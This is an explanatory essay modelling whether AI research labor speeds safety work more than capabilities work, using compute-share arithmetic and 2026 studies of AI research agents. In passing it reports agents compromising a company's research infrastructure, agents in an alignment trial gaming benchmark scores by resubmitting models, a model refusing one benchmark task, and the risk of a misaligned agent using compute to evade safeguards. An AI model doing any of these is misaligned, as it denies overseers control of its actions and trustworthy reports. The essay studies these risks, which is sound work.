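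In interpretability, small experiments have been a better guide to whether a method works on large models than to how much compute it will need there, as the earlier example of sparse autoencoders illustrates. A team can reasonably develop such a method on a small model, but success there is poor evidence that the method will find everything that matters in a large one.

The flattery team has to predict how models thousands of times larger than its own will behave. In DataDecide, predictions from small models were right about 80 percent of the time, but the target was only seven times their size and the predictions were about general abilities rather than flattery. The team could improve its chances by measuring the probability a model gives to a flattering answer instead of counting flattering answers. But if small models can't infer what the user wants to hear, even this measure may not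 show how a larger model would behave.

Safety researchers have an advantage when they study finished models, because they can test a method such as a lie detector on the company's newest one. The flattery team can't test its work this way, and neither can an architecture team, because no large model with its new design exists yet. But the weak feedback described earlier is still a problem, since a safety method can fail on a large model without anyone noticing.

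So x could easily rise faster for capabilities research than for safety research on pretraining. Suppose AI labor makes capabilities experiments ten times smaller but doesn't shrink the experiments of a safety team that studies how pretraining shapes a model's goals. If both teams have a compute share of 0.6 and 100 times as much labor as they have now, then at σ = 1 the capabilities team works 25 times as fast as it does now and the safety team works 6 times as fast.

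## Who gets the compute, and what AI labor costs to run

A safety team that can't shrink its experiments needs more chips, and it usually depends on its company for them. AI companies publish little about how they divide their money and chips, but a few figures allow a rough check of the compute shares assumed for the two illustrative teams.

### What companies spend on people and chips

According to the news site The Information, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If those two items made up its entire research budget, its compute share was 0.59 ($1 billion of $1.7 billion), almost the same as the 0.6 assumed for the capabilities team.

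The close match is partly luck. The salary figure probably includes people who do no research and leaves out company shares, a large part of many AI researchers' pay. The compute figure may be far too low, since Denain and Wu's estimates leave about $4.5 billion of R&D compute spending outside the final training runs. If all of that had paid for experiments, the compute share would have been 0.87. If staff cost three times the reported salaries, the share would have been 0.32 with the lower compute figure and 0.68 with the higher one.

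A compute share of 0.6 is a reasonable middle value, with a wide range around it. With 100 times the labor and σ = 1, capabilities research would speed up 23-fold if the share were 0.32 and 1.8-fold if it were 0.87.

| Spending | Public figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $700 million in salaries (OpenAI, 2024) | Probably leaves out company shares |
| Final training runs | About $0.5 billion (OpenAI, 2024) | Rests partly on projections shown to investors |
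| Experiments | $1 billion to $4.5 billion (OpenAI, 2024) | Depends on what counts as training |
| Running AI researchers | None | Companies publish only usage and list prices |
| Safety research | None | Companies don't agree on what counts as safety |

Cunningham and colleagues report a similar split between experiments and final runs for OLMo 3, an openly published family of models. They list "No data available" for the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers.

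### What AI workers cost

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organization used more than $600 worth of AI agents a day, at the prices customers pay. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The mean was therefore at least $940, because the top tenth contributes at least $700 to it and the next four tenths contribute at least $240.

At the $300,000 salary assumed earlier, a person costs about $1,200 per workday, so the agents cost at least three quarters as much as the people they worked for. With 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, an agent workday cost $300 or more.

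OpenAI's own cost is lower than the price customers pay, which includes a profit. But if OpenAI could have sold the same capacity to customers, that price is a fair measure of the revenue it gave up.

The amount of AI labor is still growing quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a newer OpenAI figure of 5.7 agent workdays per human workday in November 2026. It also cites Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. But Anthropic's agent sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person, so the number of agents is a poor measure of the chips they use.

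Cunningham and colleagues calculate from their model that one more point on an index of AI capabilities is worth about as much as having 16 to 35 percent more AI workers. If AI workers take up a tenth of R&D spending, that point raises total research effort by only 1.5 to 3 percent. To get the earlier figure of 9 percent per point, AI workers would have to take up 30 to 60 percent of R&D spending. Their actual share is probably lower, which is another reason to suspect that 9 percent is too high.

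AI labor uses chips even in work that needs no experiments. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce its solution to a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, generating 130 billion tokens. If the model had 100 billion parameters, like the one in the earlier table of safety projects, generating those tokens took roughly 19,000 H100 hours. Processing the text the agents read would add to this. Safety theory may need almost no compute for experiments, but a company that wants thousands of AI theorists still needs chips to run them.

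### Cheaper labor and more chips have different effects

We can work out what this means for the safety advantage by supposing that AI systems do all the research labor. A field then has one budget of compute, C, and divides it between experiments and AI researchers. Let s be the fraction that goes to experiments, and let a be the efficiency of the AI researchers, meaning how much research labor one unit of compute provides. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI labor in the same way, as compute multiplied by efficiency. At σ = 1, research output is:

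output = (sC)^γ × (a(1 − s)C)^(1 − γ)

The exponents on C add up to 1, so we can take C out:

output = C × a^(1 − γ) × s^γ × (1 − s)^(1 − γ)

The factor containing s depends only on how the field splits its compute. Output is highest when s equals γ, so the safety team uses 20 percent of its compute for experiments and the capabilities team uses 60 percent. These fractions don't change when a or C changes, so output is proportional to C × a^(1 − γ).

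If a company doubles C by buying more chips for everyone, output therefore doubles in both fields and the safety advantage stays at 1. Making AI labor ten times cheaper, so that each chip does the work of ten, multiplies safety output by 6.3 (10^0.8) and capabilities output by 2.5 (10^0.4), which raises the safety advantage to 2.5.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of σ. Both teams choose the best split each time.

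| σ | Safety speedup | Capabilities speedup | Safety advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (labor can't replace compute) | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.58 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 1.5 |

When the whole budget is compute, the safety team's advantage hardly depends on σ below σ = 1. A team that needs fewer chips for its AI workers can use the chips it saves to run more experiments, and the safety team saves more because labor was most of its cost. If experiment compute is fixed instead, the advantage disappears as σ approaches zero.

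But at σ = 0.5, these savings also raise the share of its budget that the safety team should spend on experiments, from 20 percent to 44 percent after a tenfold fall in labor costs and 71 percent after a hundredfold fall. The capabilities team's best share rises to 94 percent after the hundredfold fall. When labor is almost free, both teams spend nearly everything on experiments, so neither gains much from further savings. The safety advantage can't exceed 9 in this case.

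It is uncertain how soon AI labor will become ten times cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls 3- to 10-fold a year. If the compute needed to run AI researchers fell at the same pace, a tenfold saving would take between one and two years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that uncertainty about efficiency matters more to its forecasts than all other inputs combined. It also points out that when AI systems can do more kinds of research tasks, a company must spread its fixed stock of chips over more tasks. Greater capability alone therefore doesn't make AI labor plentiful.

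### A safety team with few chips

The calculation assumes that a team can spend all its money on chips. A team inside a company that rations chips may not be able to, in which case a low compute share becomes a disadvantage.

Suppose each team has $10 million a year. The safety team spends $2 million on chips and $8 million on salaries, while the capabilities team spends $6 million on chips and $4 million on salaries. AI then improves until a dollar of chip time buys as much research labor as ten dollars of salary. If both teams can spend their salary money on chips instead, the safety team speeds up by a factor of 6.3 and the capabilities team by a factor of 2.5, the same as before.

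If the two teams keep their people but can't get more chips, they have to run AI workers on the chips they already have. At σ = 1, the safety team does best by moving $1.44 million worth of chips from experiments to AI workers. Its labor grows only 2.8-fold and its experiments shrink by 72 percent, so it works 1.8 times as fast. The capabilities team does best by moving $2.16 million worth. Its labor grows 6.4-fold and its experiments shrink by 36 percent, so it works 1.6 times as fast. The safety advantage falls from 2.5 to 1.1.

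The safety team is at a disadvantage here because it has few chips per employee, and AI labor needs chips. The argument that AI labor favors safety therefore depends on safety teams getting many more chips than they have now, even if their experiments stay small.

### What is known about safety's share

The best-known promise of compute for safety is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had obtained by then. If OpenAI's total compute had grown 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, the pledged compute would have been 6 percent of the total after one year, less than 2 percent after two, and about 0.2 percent after four.

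OpenAI doesn't appear to have delivered even that. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing anonymous sources, that the team's compute never came close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike, who left OpenAI that month, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team the same month and moved its work into other research groups.

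If these accounts are right, at least one leading safety team had its compute rationed and needed more chips than its budget suggests.

Later commitments have been less specific. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was working to scale alignment and safety measures alongside capabilities and couldn't assume they would keep pace, but it didn't specify a share of compute. No reliable public figure exists for the share of compute that any leading AI company gives to safety research.

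In 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR planned to verify how much compute Anthropic allocates to safety, but that this part was removed from the scope midway. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the report's analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown how much a shortage of chips slows Anthropic's research.

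Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a plausible reason to hide research methods, but disclosing only the percentage of compute used for safety would reveal much less.

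Even an honest figure for the share of compute that goes to safety would depend on what the company counts as safety work, because the category has no clear boundary. A company that counts training models to follow instructions, pre-release tests and computer security might report several times as much safety compute as one that counts only alignment research. A useful figure would separate these activities, and distinguish compute for safety experiments from compute for running AIs that do safety research.

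Researchers outside the companies depend partly on grants. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for alignment research in general, not only for chips. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025, with up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, the full £5 million would buy over 3 million H100 hours, about 15 times what OpenAI used for its automated attacks on GPT‑5.6. That is a large amount for academic projects, but less than 1 percent of what OpenAI reportedly spent on research compute in 2024.

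### Whether companies have AI labor to spare

Extra AI workers add little to capabilities research when it is short of compute for experiments. If those workers cost nothing to run, a company could assign them to safety research and barely slow its capabilities research.

But a manager who cares mainly about capabilities would do better to switch off the surplus AI workers and use their chips for the experiments everyone is waiting for. A well-run capabilities program would keep doing this until one more chip would add as much by running experiments as by running AI workers. At that point, moving any AI worker to safety slows capabilities research.

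Pistillo and colleagues cite leading AI researchers who judge that if all the world's most brilliant people worked at one company but it had a hundredth of the compute, it would probably make less progress than it does today. In the formula at σ = 1, the capabilities team would need 1,000 times its present labor to make up for losing 99 percent of its experiment compute, while the safety team would need only about three times its present labor. A company would therefore lose much more by taking experiment compute from a capabilities team than from a safety team of the same size.

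OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows how quickly a lab can put chips to another use. On August 7, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, its most capable class of models. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59 percent, while allocation to other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

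OpenAI doesn't break these workloads down into safety and capabilities research, so some of the chips may have gone to safety. A rule that slows one kind of capabilities work won't necessarily free any chips for safety unless the company reserves them, because capabilities researchers have other experiments to run.

AI labor can still be cheap for safety research when it runs on chips that are less useful for experiments. Older chips, or chips without fast connections between them, may run AI workers well enough even if they are poor for large training runs. A company also has spare capacity when few customers are using its models. Human researchers who are waiting for chips, or whose work AI has taken over, could also move to safety without adding to the demand for experiment compute.

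Reserving chips for safety may slow capabilities research less than managers expect. If a company gives safety 5 percent of its research chips and capabilities the other 95, doubling safety's share reduces the capabilities team's chips by 5.3 percent. When AI does all the labor, output is proportional to chips, so safety research becomes twice as fast and capabilities research slows by the same 5.3 percent. The resulting safety advantage is 2.1, nearly as large as the advantage from a tenfold fall in the cost of AI labor. Each further doubling takes more from capabilities research, and going from 20 to 40 percent would take a quarter of its chips.

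AI agents may eventually make some of these allocation decisions. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent with that authority could approve safety experiments that waste resources, or use compute to get better at evading safeguards. They want companies to report how much experiment compute agents can allocate without human approval. If that amount becomes large, a company's official safety budget will be a poor guide to the research it supports.

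### Safety research as product development

The calculations so far assume that safety research keeps at least its present share of the chips. But a company may fund alignment research only to the extent that misalignment hurts its products. Such a company would pay to stop its agents from deleting customers' files or obeying malicious instructions hidden in web pages, because these failures reduce sales. A model that schemes but does its job well may not reduce sales, so research on scheming would get little or nothing.

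Under that policy, cheaper AI labor could reduce the safety budget. Suppose the company needs a fixed amount of safety research to keep its products acceptable. With AI labor ten times cheaper and σ = 1, it can do that research with 16 percent of the chips it used before and give the rest to capabilities. Safety research then doesn't speed up, while capabilities research speeds up at least 2.5-fold. The safety advantage is 0.4 or slightly less, even though safety research still has the lower compute share.

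Commercial interests can probably support more safety research than this objection implies. A company needs more of it as its agents become more capable, because customers give those agents more access and more chances to do damage. A company that hands its own research to AI workers also has a selfish reason to find out whether they hide mistakes or sabotage experiments. Buyers may start to choose between models partly by how far they can trust them.

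OpenAI redirected chips to safety and security work within days once misalignment threatened its own work. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute for its Astra reinforcement learning experiments went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. Total compute for those experiments had fallen sharply, so the amount spent on these runs may not have been large.

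It did so because people had discovered the failure. If a model successfully hides its goals, the company has no such reason to act, so the research needed to detect the deception depends most on chips the company has set aside in advance.

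## Measured results of AI systems doing research in both fields

The speedups calculated so far depend on assumed compute shares and uncertain values of σ. In 2026 several groups tested AI systems directly by giving them research problems and a limited amount of compute, then comparing their results with those of human researchers.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Its eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning models and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the results. Because every model tested uses the same coding agent, differences in programming skill can't explain differences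 in score.

Each attempt ends after 40 H100-hours of compute or 120 hours of elapsed time. That compute limit is slightly more than Barnett's estimate for all the experiments in the original transformer paper.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coder and the same limits but couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the baseline's compute divided by the compute the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert uses 40 hours of compute and the model uses 20, the multiplier is 2.

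The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), based on seven tasks because it refused the eighth. Three other recent models, Fable 5.1, GPT‑6 Astra and Opus 5, score between 1.3 and 1.7, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. The intervals are wide mainly because results vary greatly between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. They find that the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that.

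Final scores have risen much more slowly. The scores that models reach with all 40 hours, relative to the experts' scores, have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration. Opus 5.5 finished only 14 percent ahead of the experts. The two trends are compatible if progress slows within each attempt. If the last few percent of a score take half the chip time, a model that finishes slightly ahead of the experts will have passed their final score long before the end.

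Which trend matters more depends on the research. Using less compute to reach moderately good results helps a team that needs many of them, but the final score may matter more to a team that must make a nearly reliable safeguard extremely reliable.

### What better experiments do to the safety advantage

Jaffe and Sherburn treat choosing better experiments as a multiplier on experiment compute, so it has the effect of adding chips rather than labor and helps the illustrative capabilities team more than the safety team.

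Suppose both teams have 100 times their present labor, and their AI researchers also get 2.3 times as much out of each chip. At σ = 1, the safety advantage falls from 6.3 to 4.5. At σ = 0.5, it falls only from 2.9 to 2.8, but capabilities research goes 3.8 times as fast as today instead of 1.7 times.

If the multiplier doubled every three months for another year, it would reach about 37. If this carried over to real research in both fields, the safety advantage would fall to only about 1.5 at either value of σ. The formula's hundredfold increase in labor may already include some of this gain, so the advantage might fall less. Either way, having many AI researchers favors safety, but the advantage shrinks as they get better at saving compute.

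Jaffe and Sherburn also use their trend to test whether capabilities progress would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition for sustaining itself. Since December 2025, each additional point on an index of AI capabilities has come with about 16 percent more effective compute for experiments. They calculate that in a fully automated lab, this would be enough for progress to sustain itself under most of the plausible assumptions. It wouldn't be enough if a third of research spending still went to people and more than about 30 percent went to experiments. They describe these results as naive extrapolations.

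### More thinking per experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn also varied how much reasoning Opus 5 did about its experiments. Its compute multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium effort and 1.29 at maximum effort. In another version, the model had to produce 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. On the six tasks in this comparison, that version was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the maximum-effort version, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no gain.

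This is direct evidence that labor can save compute. The model, the coder and the chip stayed the same, and with more thinking the model reached the same scores in fewer chip hours. If σ were zero and compute were the limit, the extra thinking would not have helped. The version that did the most thinking often predicted results before running an experiment, set conditions for stopping early, and searched the literature more widely. Davidson expected abundant labor to save compute in ways like these.

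The experiment doesn't provide a value for σ, though. Estimating it requires knowing how quickly the savings shrink as thinking increases, and the gain from the last step is too uncertain to show this.

The version with extra thinking cost 53 percent more per run but needed about 28 percent less chip time to reach the same score. If spending is spread evenly over a run, reaching that score cost about 11 percent more. A team with rationed chips would probably accept the higher cost, but a team that can buy chips freely would do slightly better with less thinking and more experiments.

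The multiplier also leaves out the chips that run the agents. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, about $100 for the H100 and the rest for running AI models. If a company's agents and experiments use the same limited supply of chips, the company saves less compute than the multiplier of 2.3 suggests.

Predicting an experiment's result could make running it unnecessary. On 1,173 experiments from four tasks, the best models closed about half the accuracy gap between naively guessing that the score would stay the same and making the best predictions that random variation allows. At the current pace, models would not close 90 percent of this gap until 2030.

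### Short tasks with a clear score

TasteVal tasks are much easier to check than most research. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, scores vary little between repetitions, and the researcher can see how well each attempt worked. To measure how much this helps, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts always had scores. But the result suggests that AI labor may save much less compute on safety questions for which nobody has a good measure of success.

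The tasks may not require much originality either. An AI rater found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' final submissions or in the human experts' submissions.

All the experiments ran one at a time on a single chip, whereas frontier experiments run in parallel on many chips. A multiplier of 2 means that a researcher needs half the time on the same hardware, not that a large experiment would work with half as many chips. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI labor can save compute in small, well-defined projects, but weak evidence that it can do so in near-frontier experiments, where a compute shortage should slow capabilities research most.

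### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested AI systems on alignment research in two trials, the first published in April 2026. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Jan Leike, repeats Leike's 2022 claim that alignment research is short of people. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether AI can speed up alignment researchers as much as it helps the people who develop new models.

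The agents studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. The trial measured success by how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of this gap in a week. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of compute.

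The two people's time would have cost about $12,000 at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its next trial. The agents cost at least as much in total but worked ten times as many hours. People still chose the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic releases.

The second trial, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered more of the field. It used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures, including flattery, deception and power seeking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 (a newer Nvidia chip), and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The agent couldn't copy behavior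 from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it clearly worsened the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on an unseen benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

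Anthropic describes the winning training data, about 2,400 examples, as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training. But the agent optimized for the same ten failures that the test measured, while Anthropic's normal training has to cover many others. The early version had also received some alignment training beforehand.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and Chen and colleagues then tested the proposals. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150.

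In Anthropic's most striking result, on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent. But the 20 percent is an average over six human proposals, and Claude's best method was only about 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, which suggests that they could work on problems like these without human direction. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and no attempt confirmed as cheating became a reported method.

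The trial shows that AI labor can speed up safety research on failures that people already know how to measure. Rare or unknown failures have no benchmark to improve on, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They worry that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Each test would then need a long run instead of a 30-minute one, so safety research would need more compute per idea, and alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities.

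### Research questions without a score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running AI models, and compute for experiments. One of each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

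The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken software environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed one of the papers, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original authors. The agents then dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and settled for negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five hours. AI reviewers found many of the same faults that human reviewers did, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

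More labor or compute would therefore probably not have saved these papers. The speedup formula assumes that additional AI labor does the same work as a field's existing labor, but these agents couldn't yet do an essential part of that work. They could still help a human researcher who chooses the questions and recognizes dead ends, as far as that person's time allows.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the organizers are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, and they disclose this. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT‑5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw similar failures, though this agent spent its $3,000 in about two days. They haven't yet tested the models that did best on TasteVal.

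Opus 4.8 took part in all three studies, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast. Its compute multiplier on TasteVal is 0.84 (interval 0.45 to 1.78), which makes it roughly equal to the best experts. It also beat the human proposals in the alignment trial. The major difference from the third study is that people had already defined success in these two.

### What companies report about their own speedup

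AI companies make broader claims about how much AI speeds up their research. These figures are self-reported, and they don't separate safety from capabilities.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with its best model compared with what they would produce with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and notes that developers can overestimate such gains. It also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By then, human code review had become a bottleneck.

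Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. This is capabilities work that needs little compute and has an exact score, so Wehner would expect AI to help with it early. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training.

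The company has less evidence about judgment. It asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. An AI judge preferred the suggestion from the company's best model to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But when the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has announced it may soon reach "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. They also cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

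According to Pistillo and colleagues, an outside examination of Anthropic by METR found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thinks AI systems probably contributed to this. The doubling isn't a speedup in the sense used here, because other changes, such as more chips, may also have contributed.

### Comparing the two fields

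None of these studies measures safety and capabilities research on matched terms. The table shows how much their conditions differ.

| | Jaffe and Sherburn | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Both, without separate results | Safety | One question on controlling models' personas, one on detecting unfamiliar data |
| Experiment compute | 40 H100 hours per attempt | Half an H200 hour per method, about 150 methods | Hundreds of chip hours |
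| Human comparison | Best expert attempt; median of 67 hours' work | Best untested proposal, up to 8 hours' work | Standards of the original authors, after months of work |
| Measure of success | Score on hidden test data | Benchmarks for known failures | Expert review |
| Result for Opus 4.8 | 0.84 times the experts' compute efficiency | Better than the best human proposal on all seven failures compared | 2 and 1 out of 6 |

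The alignment agents competed against people who couldn't test their ideas, while the experts in TasteVal had days of experiments and constant feedback. The table therefore doesn't show that AI is better at alignment research than at capabilities research.

The compute shares are easier to compare, at least roughly. For Opus 5.5 on TasteVal, experiments made up about 35 percent of the cost of a run. In the alignment trial, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. Testing 150 methods took 75 chip hours, or about another $190 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for an H100. Compute was therefore 16 percent of the total, excluding the compute for scoring. If each agent kept a chip reserved for the full 48 hours, the share was 38 percent.

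The two shares are similar because the researchers chose small experiments for both fields. The capabilities work measured so far therefore leaves out the large experiments that are supposed to give safety research its advantage.

TasteVal comes closest to a matched comparison because it applies the same limits and the same kind of human baseline to pretraining tasks and at least one alignment task. But Jaffe and Sherburn don't report results by field, and the multipliers for individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. With only eight tasks, even a large difference between safety and capabilities would be hard to distinguish from chance.
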